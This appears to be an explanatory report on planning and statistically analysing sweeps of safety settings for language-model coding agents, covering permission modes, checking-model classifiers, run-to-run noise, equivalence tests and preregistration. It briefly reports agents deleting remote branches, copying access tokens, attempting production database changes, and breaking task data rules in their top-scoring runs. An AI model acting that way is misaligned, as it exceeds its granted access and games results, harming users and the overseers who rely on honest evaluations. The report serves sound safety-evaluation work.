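# Designing and analysing sweeps of safety settings for language model agents

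## What a sweep of safety settings is, and why single runs mislead

A sweep of safety settings is an experiment in which an evaluator runs an AI agent on a set of tasks under many combinations of safety settings, such as the point at which the agent must ask a person for approval. The evaluator then compares how often the agent did something unsafe and how often it finished the work, looking for a combination that is safe enough to deploy and still leaves the agent useful. Finding one is hard because unsafe actions are rare, every run costs money, and the same agent often behaves differently when it repeats a task.

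### The parts of a sweep

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next action. The *scaffold*, sometimes called the harness, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and control flow. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that engineers commonly evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. Most safety settings are part of the system.

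A *setting* (a "factor" in experimental design) is one adjustable part of the safety arrangement, and a *level* is a value it takes in the sweep. A *configuration*, or cell, is a combination of one level from every setting. A *run* is one attempt by the agent at one task under one configuration. A *judge* (a program, another model or a person) scores each run. The main outcome here is the *unsafe-action rate*, the share of runs with at least one action that the evaluator defined in advance as unsafe.

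Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, has several settings of this kind. Anthropic's documentation lists six permission modes. Manual mode stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network requests, while bypassPermissions mode drops nearly all prompts. Of three other modes, one lets the agent edit files in its working folder without asking, another restricts it to planning, and the third refuses any action that would otherwise need a prompt. In auto mode, now the default for terminal sessions, a second model (the classifier) reviews actions in the user's place and blocks some, such as production deployments and mass deletion of cloud storage. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users cannot change these two limits, so nobody outside Anthropic can sweep them.

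Safety text in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before its task, is a weaker kind of setting. Anthropic explains that such text shapes what Claude tries to do but does not change what Claude Code allows. Safety text can also encourage less caution. For example, OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* offers sample wording that lets the model take reversible or read-only actions without asking permission. Other settings are numerical, such as step limits and the score above which a content filter blocks a text.

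The rest of this report uses one invented example. A company wants to deploy a coding agent and must choose between two levels for each of five settings.

| Setting (invented) | Looser level | Stricter level |
|---|---|---|
| A: escalation threshold | ask a person only before irreversible actions | ask before any action outside the project folder |
| B: network access | open | approved sites only |
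| C: safety instructions | absent | present |
| D: checking model | off | on |
| E: step limit before a human check-in | 100 steps | 25 steps |

The baseline configuration has every setting at its looser level, and 8% of baseline runs contain an unsafe action. The company has 200 tasks and can pay for 3,200 runs. Five settings with two levels each make 2⁵ = 32 configurations, so an even split gives each configuration 100 runs, which is too few to try every task once.

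### Outcomes that pull against each other

If unsafe actions were the only concern, the company could switch the agent off. Every setting in the table improves safety but sacrifices something else, usually completed tasks, time or attention.

Most of the dangers are mundane. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of incidents in which agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database. A stricter classifier would stop more of these actions but also raise more false alarms, blocking harmless actions that the user wanted. The second stage of Anthropic's classifier cuts false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions.

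Asking for human approval more often can also make people review each request less carefully. Users of Claude Code accept 93% of the prompts they see, and Anthropic describes an approval fatigue in which people stop reading what they approve. Reviewer load is also easy to measure wrongly, because sweeps usually run unattended. In current versions of Claude Code, an unattended run starts in Manual mode, and the program denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has set up a way to grant it. A developer who overlooked this would test an agent whose every approval request fails and report the result as the safety of human oversight.

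Runs also cost money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (a token is a word or a piece of one). A hypothetical run that reads 500,000 tokens and writes 20,000 would cost $4.80 before any discount for cached text, and 3,200 such runs would cost about $15,000. Calls to a checking model cost extra.

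### The statistics, in small examples

Suppose that 16 of 200 baseline runs contain an unsafe action, which gives the 8%. Another 200 runs would probably give a different count. The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically strays from the long-run rate by luck alone. For a rate p from n independent runs it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.08 × 0.92/200) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. A *95% confidence interval* reaches about two standard errors to either side, here from 4.2% to 11.8%. Over many repetitions of the experiment, about 95% of the intervals made this way would contain the true rate. With the 100 runs that each of the 32 configurations can have, the standard error is 2.7 points and the interval stretches from 2.7% to 13.3%. Halving a standard error takes four times the runs.

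Now the company switches on the checking model and sees 10 unsafe runs in 200, or 5%. The *null hypothesis* is that the checking model makes no difference. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The gap of 3 points has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which gives a p-value of 0.22. This is well above 0.05, the conventional threshold below which researchers call a result statistically significant. The result doesn't show that the checking model is useless, because the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from −1.8 to 7.8 points. The data are about as compatible with a slight increase in unsafe runs as with their near-disappearance.

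*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size. If the checking model really halved the unsafe-action rate, from 8% to 4%, a comparison of 200 runs with it and 200 without it would reach significance only about 39% of the time.

### The same agent, run again

How much do real agents vary from one attempt to the next? Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent has to resolve a real issue from a software project and automated tests judge the repair. They combined three models with two scaffolds at two temperatures, which makes twelve configurations, and sent each through the whole benchmark ten times. That produced 60,000 trajectories, a trajectory being the full record of one run. (They use "run" for a complete trip through the benchmark; "pass" will stand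 for that here.)

Most published scores rest on a single pass. The best and worst of the ten passes with the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The model Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold, for example, solved 21.4% of the tasks on its worst pass and 26.4% on its best. The standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, two passes by the same agent differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, so a 2-point gain measured with one pass per version is weak evidence that the new version is better. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Nine passes for each of two agents come to 9,000 runs, nearly three times the invented company's budget.

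Results on individual tasks vary more between runs than the average does. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. For safety, the worrying figure is how often an agent acts unsafely at least once. If an agent has an 8% chance of taking an unsafe action on each attempt at a task, it has a 34% chance of taking at least one in five independent attempts.

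Runs can vary even when the randomness in a model's sampling is turned off. A model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens and drawing one, and the *temperature* controls how often it draws a less likely token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, so identical inputs should give identical runs. However, five of the six model–scaffold pairings still had standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.8 points at temperature 0. Compared with the developers' recommended temperatures, the standard deviation rose in four pairings and fell in none. The rises may be due to chance, since a standard deviation from ten passes is itself uncertain by roughly a quarter, but a large fall would have been easy to detect.

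Repeated runs can differ partly because of how servers do arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to batching, in which a server processes many users' requests together. The size of the batch affects the order of the arithmetic, and that size depends on how busy the server is. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

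An agent then builds on the swapped token. In the trajectories that Bjarnason and colleagues compared, the first difference typically came within the first 1% of the text. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler of the two scaffolds, the median first difference came at token 5 at the model's usual temperature and at token 56, a sentence or two later, at temperature 0. In one pair of temperature-0 runs, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a change to Django, a web framework. At token 94 it wrote "search for" a piece of code in one run and "check" the source in the other. In the first run it then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

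Temperature 0 can also change the agent under test. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold, a gap far larger than noise would explain. A company that sweeps at 0 and deploys at 1.0 has measured a configuration it will not use. Developers using the newest models have largely lost the choice of temperature. OpenAI tells them to remove the temperature parameter whenever a GPT-6 model reasons, which GPT-6 Astra always does, and Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave it out. Some services accept a fixed random seed, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a best effort at repeating a response. Thinking Machines showed that operators who run their own servers can make the arithmetic repeatable. Even then, a repeatable run is one sample of the agent's behaviour, and repeating it doesn't show how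 often that behaviour occurs.

The Bjarnason study used models from 2025 and measured task success, not safety. Newer work suggests that the age of the models matters little. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model, all with 2026 models, 52 times each on the same machine-learning task. The typical spread within one pairing was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. When they compared two pairings that used the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. The average was steadier in *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, where the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale over five repeats. But 16 of its 32 test points passed in some repeats and failed in others, so a stable overall score does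 not mean that the individual results are stable.

Model judges also add noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, used a model judge to score the same recorded runs three times. The success rate had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.95 points across those scorings, about the same as from rerunning the agents (0.7 to 1.2 points).

Evidence on safety outcomes is thinner and more mixed. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 attack cases three times under one configuration and found the overall rate of successful attacks fairly stable. In 27 of 30 risk categories, the number of successful attacks varied by at most one, but the categories averaged only two cases each, so it could hardly have varied more. In the flight-delay task that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used, ten of their 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven highest-scoring runs. Choosing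 the run with the best score would therefore have selected one that broke the rules. Violations ranged from none in 52 runs for some pairings to five in 52 for another, but this difference could be due to chance. If two pairings broke the rules equally often, five violations between them would all fall in the same pairing about 6% of the time, and a gap this large is more likely when comparing the highest and lowest of six pairings.

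### Three errors that a sweep invites

A sweep adds to these difficulties because it makes many comparisons and divides the runs among them, so it can miss a real effect. If a checking model halved the unsafe-action rate, the invented company would miss the effect about six times in ten with 200 runs on each side, and might drop the model as a needless expense.

The company can also report an effect that does not exist. Suppose none of the five settings does anything, and the company tests each one at the 0.05 threshold. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 23%, and it rises if the company also tests combinations.

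The chosen configuration can also look safer than it is. Suppose again that the settings do nothing, so all 32 configurations have a true unsafe-action rate of 8%, and each is run 100 times. There is a 70% chance that at least one will show three or fewer unsafe runs. The company would naturally pick that one and announce a rate of 3% or lower, but the rate after deployment would still be 8%.

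## Fixing the question, the outcomes and the decision rule in advance

All three errors get worse when an evaluator decides what to look for after seeing the results. The evaluator can limit them by writing down the question, the outcomes and the rule for choosing a configuration before the sweep starts. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, likewise places defining objectives before running tests and analysing the results.

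### Four questions and their null hypotheses

A sweep usually serves one of four purposes, and each needs a different spread of runs.

| Purpose | Question | Null hypothesis | Suitable sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Which settings matter? | Changing this setting does not change the unsafe-action rate | many settings, two levels each |
| Optimising | Where does a setting's best value lie? | No value in between does better than both ends of the range | few settings, three or more levels |
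| Certifying | Is this configuration below the risk limit? | Its unsafe-action rate is at or above the limit | one configuration, many runs |
| Non-inferiority | Is a cheaper configuration no worse? | Its unsafe-action rate is higher by at least a stated margin | two configurations, same tasks |

The *margin* in the last row is the smallest increase in the unsafe-action rate that the company would not accept in return for the saving. An *equivalence* test applies the margin in both directions, so its null hypothesis is that the two rates differ by at least the margin.

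A screening sweep with too few runs leaves the company without evidence that a setting matters. In certifying and non-inferiority testing, the null hypothesis is the dangerous case, so too few runs leave the configuration unapproved. The even split of 100 runs per configuration can be enough for screening, because every run provides information about every setting, but it gives too few runs to certify any one configuration.

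### Why "no significant difference" does not show equal safety

The earlier comparison found no significant difference between 200 runs with the checking model and 200 without it. If the company dropped the model to save money, its unsafe-action rate could still rise by as much as 7.8 percentage points, the upper end of the 95% interval.

A smaller experiment makes this mistake easier to make. With 20 runs in each condition, the difference between 1 unsafe run and 5 is not significant either (p = 0.18 on an exact test for small counts), although the observed rate rises from 5% to 25%. An evaluator who treats non-significance as proof of safety therefore has a reason to do as few runs as possible. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it.

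The mistake is common. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence after an ordinary test found no significant difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a model compressed to use fewer computing resources matched its original. None had a numerical margin stated in advance.

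*Through the looking glass* describes the standard remedy in medical research. Researchers choose a margin, compute a confidence interval (usually 90%) for the difference between two treatments, and call the treatments equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. For non-inferiority, only the unfavourable end has to lie inside it. In the invented comparison, the 90% interval for the increase from dropping the checking model runs from −1.0 to 7.0 points. The upper end exceeds a margin of 2 points, so the company has not shown that it can do without the model.

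The number of runs that such a test needs depends heavily on the margin. Singh uses the formula

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × s / m)²,

where m is the margin and s is the standard deviation of the difference between one run of each configuration. The value 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly approving a worse configuration at 5%, and 0.842 gives 80% power in a non-inferiority test if the two are in fact equally safe. For independent runs at a shared rate p, s = √(2p(1 − p)). If both configurations have a true rate of 4%, a 2-point margin takes about 1,190 runs of each. A 1-point margin takes about 4,750 of each, roughly three times the company's whole budget.

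When both configurations attempt the same tasks, s² is roughly the share of tasks on which their results disagree. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems and found their scores 0.58 points apart, but one version alone solved 9.1% of the problems and the other alone solved 8.5%. Two safety configurations with the same unsafe-action rate could likewise fail on different tasks, which matters if some failures are more serious than others. At the rate of disagreement Singh found, showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power takes about 3,780 problems. Singh calculates 2,730, but the formula behind that figure gives only 60% power in a two-sided equivalence test.

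The company has to set the margin before it sees the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports, for several results, the smallest margin that the data would have satisfied, but rightly does not claim that these results show equivalence. One replication would have passed only with a margin of 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper treats it as inconclusive. Small losses can also accumulate. If the company makes five cost cuts and tests each against the previous configuration, the unsafe-action rate could rise by nearly 10 points without any step reaching the 2-point margin. Comparing every candidate with one fixed reference avoids this.

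### What counts as unsafe

The scoring rule can affect the measured result more than the settings do. Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's output, and the model's reported accuracy went from 23% to 57%.

A definition of an unsafe action should be specific enough for two people reading the same log to agree on whether one occurred, and broad enough to cover different ways of causing the same harm. If it covers only the delete command, it misses an agent that empties the same file with a script. A setting that made the agent switch from the command to the script would then look like an improvement.

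The company also has to decide whether blocked attempts count as unsafe. A checking model works by stopping actions, so if every attempt counts, it may appear to achieve nothing. If only executed actions count, the result describes the whole system, which is what the company will deploy. The invented company uses executed actions as its main outcome. It records blocked attempts separately, because an agent that often attempts dangerous actions relies on the checking model to catch every one.

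By this definition a run in which the agent does nothing is perfectly safe, so the company needs a measure of usefulness as well.

### A weighted score or a limit

A weighted score can combine the two outcomes by subtracting w times the unsafe-action rate from the percentage of tasks completed. The weight w is the number of completed tasks that one unsafe run cancels out. The table applies three weights to three invented configurations.

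| Configuration (invented) | Unsafe-action rate | Tasks completed | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 3 | Score, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8% | 76% | **68** | 52 | 36 |
| Middle | 5% | 72% | 67 | **57** | 47 |
| Strict | 2% | 60% | 58 | 54 | **50** |

Each configuration wins under one of the weights, and changing the weight doesn't change how the agent behaved. Someone who sets the weight after seeing the results can therefore choose which configuration wins.

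The alternative is to set a limit on the unsafe-action rate and choose the most useful configuration that meets it. With a limit of 4%, only the strict configuration qualifies. Setting the limit is also a judgement, since raising it to 6% would change the choice to the middle configuration. But managers, customers and regulators can discuss a rate more easily than a weight, and no number of completed tasks can make up for exceeding the limit.

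One drawback of a 4% limit is that it accepts a configuration at 3.9% and rejects one at 4.1%, however many more tasks the second completes. Another is that it gives no credit for going far below 4%. A weighted score makes sense when the evaluator can credibly value both outcomes on the same scale. The invented company can't do that for the loss of a production database, so it uses a limit.

### These tasks, or tasks like them

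A rate measured on 200 tasks can support a claim about those tasks or about the larger population they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (performance on a fixed set of test items) from *generalized accuracy* (performance on all potential items similar to them). The same distinction applies to rates of unsafe actions.

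The two claims have different margins of error. Suppose that 160 of the company's tasks never provoke an unsafe action and the other 40 provoke one in 40% of runs, which again averages 8%. With one run per task, the standard error is 1.5 points for these 200 tasks and 1.9 points for the population of tasks. With 16 runs per task, which would use the whole budget, the standard errors fall to 0.4 and 1.2 points. Repeating the same 200 tasks can't bring the standard error for the population below 1.1 points, because another draw of tasks might contain more or fewer of the risky ones.

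NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across similar tasks. A company can use the narrower interval, for benchmark accuracy, to check whether an update broke anything on its standard tests. It needs the wider interval, for generalized accuracy, to decide whether to deploy. Even the wider interval covers only tasks similar to those in the benchmark.

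### Preregistration

*Preregistration* means committing publicly to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much freedom an evaluator has without it. The study measured anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate, in 2,430 versions of the same experiment. The results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than people typically show. The versions covered nine models and five questions, so some of that spread must reflect real differences, but an author could have reported only the results that suited their argument.

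Evaluators using Vaccaro's template specify the exact model version and full prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule. They also record the judge's prompt and version, the treatment of refusals and malformed outputs, and the history of pilot testing. An evaluator may change the design based on a pilot, provided the plan includes the rule for the change.

Vaccaro argues that cheap reruns worsen the problem preregistration is meant to address, in reply to some economists who object that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. For example, at the earlier hypothetical price of $4.80 a run, the invented company could repeat a disappointing configuration's 100 runs for $480 and keep the better result.

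A harder objection is that a researcher can try everything first and register only what worked. Ordinary preregistration relies on the data not existing yet, but researchers can test a released model privately before they register. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the analysis and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They built two tasks with no real effect and looked for prompts and parameters that produced a false one. In about 73% of cases, the false effect did not carry over to the next model.

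Luck could explain much of that figure in one of the tasks, which used 100 pairs of food diaries. In that task, a result counted as a false effect if it was 53% or more when the correct figure was 50%. A model guessing at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so 69% of such effects would disappear on the next model anyway. A company that has to deploy a particular model can't wait for the next one, but it can hold back tasks on which nobody has run the agent.

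### The frozen run list

A plan for a sweep should include a *manifest*, a complete list of the planned runs in the order they will take place. The order should be random, because if all the baseline runs were on Monday and all the strict ones on Friday, a change to the model's servers in between would look like an effect of the settings.

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more careful examples in *Beyond End-to-End Success*. They tested whether a hint about network services helped an agent find information it needed later in a simulated attack. Each of 92 versions of the task ran once with the hint, once with an uninformative message of the same length and once with no message, for 276 runs in total. The team fixed the model, limits and condition of every run in a manifest and stored the run order in advance. Digital fingerprints of the messages and the agent's scaffold made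 any later change to them detectable. The software logged what happened to each run in a ledger that it could add to but not overwrite.

Seven runs crashed, five with the uninformative message, two with no message and none with the hint. The team left them in the ledger and did not rerun them. Rerunning only some crashes would have given some conditions extra chances, and deleting the records would have hidden the uneven pattern. The original plan had no rule for crashed runs, so the team wrote one before looking at the outcomes and disclosed the change. Among the 87 complete pairs, the hint raised the share of runs that found the information from 65.5% to 95.4%. The p-value stayed below 0.00001 whether the team assumed that all five missing runs had succeeded or that all five had failed.

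Software can enforce some of these rules. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the program would not start a run if the protocol file differed by even one byte from the committed version. The researchers also never repeated a run that had given a valid result.

The timing of a registration determines what it protects against. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested whether a hidden coordinator changes how groups of AI agents behave. Fukui registered the study on 15 March 2026, a day after finishing data collection for the first part and while collection for the second was under way. According to the paper, the hypotheses and analysis plan came before any data analysis, though readers have to take this on trust. If so, the registration guards against choosing hypotheses or tests to fit the results, and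 Fukui did report one result that went in the opposite direction to the prediction. Early transcripts could still have influenced the design or the number of runs.

A private freeze has a similar weakness. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) publishes a fingerprint of its plan, which lets readers check a copy, but no outsider recorded the time of the freeze. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) froze its plan before the main runs, but froze its analysis program only after trying it on the three of four configurations that had finished. The researchers disclosed that this trial had shown them estimates.

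### The invented company's plan

The company deposits the following plan, invented like the rest of the example, in a public registry before its first run.

1. The question is which of the 32 configurations completes the most tasks with an unsafe-action rate below 4%. The effects of the five separate settings are a secondary question.
2. The 200 tasks are a random draw from past requests that involved shared code, credentials or live data. The company's claim is about requests of that kind.
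3. An unsafe action is an executed action, not required by the task, that deletes or overwrites anything outside the project folder, uses a credential that the task did not supply, or sends company data to an unapproved site. It counts even if the reviewer approved it. A judge model with a fixed version and prompt scores every log.
4. A program stands in for the human reviewer and grants only the requests that the task's author listed as necessary.
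5. After the sweep, the company discards every configuration with an observed unsafe-action rate of 4% or more. From the rest it takes the one that completes the most tasks. If others come within 2 points of it, the company takes whichever of the group sends the fewest approval requests.
6. It then runs the chosen configuration on tasks that no earlier stage used, and deploys it only if a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the unsafe-action rate is below 4%. If the configuration fails, the company deploys nothing and does not try the runner-up on the same tasks.
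7. A cheaper configuration may replace the chosen one later if it meets the same 4% limit and a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin, always measured against the configuration chosen here.
8. The company stores the full run list in random order before each stage. A run that reaches a time or step limit counts as valid but incomplete. If a run crashes after an unsafe action, it counts as unsafe. Other crashed runs stay in the ledger without a rerun, and the company reports the result with all of them counted as safe and with all of them counted as unsafe.
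9. A pilot may change the number of tasks, the number of repeats and the choice of combinations. It may not change the definition of an unsafe action, the limit or the margin.

Rule 8 exists because an agent can crash a run by deleting files that its own environment needs, and leaving out that run would hide the kind of action the company is looking for. Rule 6 exists because, on 100 runs, rule 5 can easily pick a configuration that did well by luck. Rule 4 is a weakness because the stand-in never gets tired or approves out of habit, so the sweep may overstate how much safety human approval adds.

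The plan doesn't yet divide the 3,200 runs between the pilot, the sweep and the final check, because the right division depends on how much results vary between tasks and between repeats of the same task.

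## Measuring the noise with a pilot

A pilot is a small trial of the sweep, used to measure how noisy the results are. The invented company uses 320 runs, a tenth of its budget, for its pilot. It draws 40 of its 200 tasks at random and runs each task four times in the baseline configuration and four times with only the checking model added. Repeating each task helps to distinguish a risky task from an unlucky run, which is impossible with a single run per task.

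| Number of tasks (invented) | Unsafe runs out of 4, baseline | Unsafe runs out of 4, checking model on |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 40 | 13 of 160 runs | 6 of 160 runs |

The unsafe-action rate falls from 8.1% to 3.8%, but only seven tasks produced any unsafe runs, which is too few to tell whether the checking model works. The pilot can still give rough estimates of how much of the variation comes from the tasks, the repeats, the judge, and differences in a setting's effect from task to task.

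### Variation between tasks and between repeats

The *within-task variance* measures how much repeated runs of the same task differ. If a share p of a task's T runs are unsafe, the estimate is p(1 − p) × T/(T − 1). With four runs, this gives 0.33 for a task with two unsafe runs, 0.25 for one or three, and 0 for none. The average over the 40 baseline tasks is 0.048.

The *between-task variance* measures how much the tasks differ in their true risk. The 40 baseline averages have a variance of 0.040, but part of that is due to chance, because each average comes from only four runs. Chance accounts for 0.048/4 = 0.012, which leaves a between-task variance of 0.028.

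For n tasks with T repeats each, the two combine as

Var(mean) = between-task variance/n + within-task variance/(nT).

This gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points for the pilot's baseline rate. Extra tasks shrink both terms, while extra repeats shrink only the last. With a fixed number of runs, an evaluator who wants a precise average should therefore use every available task before repeating any, as Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues point out in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025). In their example, the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, and 100 tasks with four trials each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 trials each.

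Many evaluators measure run-to-run noise by repeating a whole benchmark and taking the spread of the total scores. Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this wastes information. In a simulation with 100 questions, five passes and answers decided by coin toss, the noise estimate from the five totals has about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the question-level results. A company that keeps the result of every task therefore needs far fewer passes to measure how random its agent is.

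When a lower temperature removes run-to-run variation, it can increase the variation between tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the within-question variance but triples the between-question variance, which repeated runs can't reduce.

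### Comparing two configurations on the same tasks

When two configurations attempt the same tasks, shared difficulty cancels. A task that is equally risky under both adds nothing to the variance of the difference. What remains is the *task-by-setting variance*, the extent to which the setting's true effect differs from task to task:

Var(difference) = task-by-setting variance/n + (within-task variance of A + within-task variance of B)/(nT).

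In the pilot, the checking model removed every unsafe run from four tasks and changed nothing in three others. The 40 task-level differences have a variance of 0.022. Random variation between repeats accounts for 0.017 of it, which leaves a task-by-setting variance of about 0.005. The reduction of 4.4 points has a standard error of 2.3 points. If the company had given each configuration a different set of 40 tasks, the standard error would have been 3.9 points.

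The company can now project the precision of a larger experiment with all 200 tasks.

| Repeats per task in each configuration (invented) | Standard error of the baseline rate | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 4 | 1.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 8 | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Unlimited | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |

Repeats soon stop improving the estimate of a single rate, as in the earlier example, but they keep improving a comparison. Wang found the same pattern on capability benchmarks, where randomness in the answers usually added more noise to a comparison of two models than the choice of questions did. In one example, an unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference on SWE-bench Verified between two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. Pairing the results task by task put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging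 over five successive stages of training raised it to 3.5. Wang's data only cover whether answers were correct, so a safety evaluator has to check in a pilot whether the pattern holds.

A pilot of this size gives only rough variances. The estimated task-by-setting variance of 0.005 has a standard error of about 0.013, so the pilot doesn't show whether the checking model works better on some tasks than on others. If the true value were one standard error higher, even unlimited repeats would only reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.9 points, instead of 0.5. The company should therefore plan for a range of variances. The number of tasks and repeats it needs also depends on the size of effect it wants to detect, which the next section covers.

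### Clustering and the intraclass correlation

Repeats of one task form a *cluster*, a group of results that tend to resemble each other. The usual formula treats the 160 baseline runs as 160 independent pieces of evidence and gives a standard error of 2.2 points, where the correct figure is 3.2. A *clustered standard error* repairs this by adding a term for the resemblance:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(independent) + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

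Here N is the number of runs, s is 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one, s̄ is the average of s, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs from the same cluster. If unsafe runs bunch together in a few tasks, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

The correction can be large. Miller applied it to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. It nearly doubled on a mathematics test that repeats 250 questions in ten languages. The company's tasks may also have clusters. If several come from the same code repository, for example, the repository would be the right cluster.

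When settings are compared on the same tasks, the independence formula can instead overstate the standard error. For the pilot's 4.4-point reduction, it gives 2.6 points rather than the correct 2.3, because it ignores that the shared tasks' difficulty cancels in the comparison.

The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) measures this resemblance as the between-task variance divided by the sum of the between-task and within-task variances. An ICC of 1 means that repeats of the same task always end the same way, and an ICC of 0 means that all tasks carry the same risk. The pilot's baseline has an ICC of 0.37. With T repeats per task, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by about 1 + (T − 1) × ICC, which is 2.1 here.

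Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, with 64 trials per question. It ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. They interpret a higher ICC as greater consistency and recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises, but their own results are evidence against this interpretation. On the hardest questions, GPT-5's ICC was about twice GPT-4o's, but so was its within-question variance (0.094 against 0.044). GPT-4o was fairly consistent on these questions, getting 93% of attempts wrong, and its ICC was low because its success rate hardly varied from question to question. A very safe configuration could have a low ICC for the same reason, so evaluators should report the between-question and within-question variances along with the ICC.

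They also give two conflicting formulas for the standard error. The simple one assumes independent runs, so it ignores clustering. The later one is the variance formula above, which accounts for clustering. For GPT-5's score of 44.2% on the 26 hardest questions, the simple formula would give a 95% interval from about 42% to 47%. Their results table gives 28.1% to 60.4%, so they evidently did not use the simple formula there. An evaluator who used it would report an interval less than a sixth as wide as it should be.

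A smaller problem is that the paper's estimate of the between-task variance does not subtract the variance due to luck, so it is too high when the number of repeats, T, is small. This omission would raise the ICC in the company's pilot from 0.37 to 0.45. It also explains most of why the paper's ICC falls as trials accumulate and settles only after 8 to 32 of them. With the subtraction, a pilot still needs repeats for precision, but not to remove this bias.

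### Resampling whole tasks

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty without a formula for the standard error. The company draws 40 tasks from its 40 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all eight runs of each task it draws, recomputes the difference between the configurations, and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these differences form the 95% confidence interval. Drawing single runs instead of whole tasks would repeat the error of treating runs of the same task as independent.

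The interval for the checking model runs from 0.6 to 9.4 points, which excludes zero, but the company should not trust this result yet because the whole reduction comes from four tasks. If the checking model had no effect, four changed tasks would all move in the same direction one time in eight. A bootstrap only resamples the tasks in the pilot, so it tends to understate the uncertainty when the result depends on a few of them.

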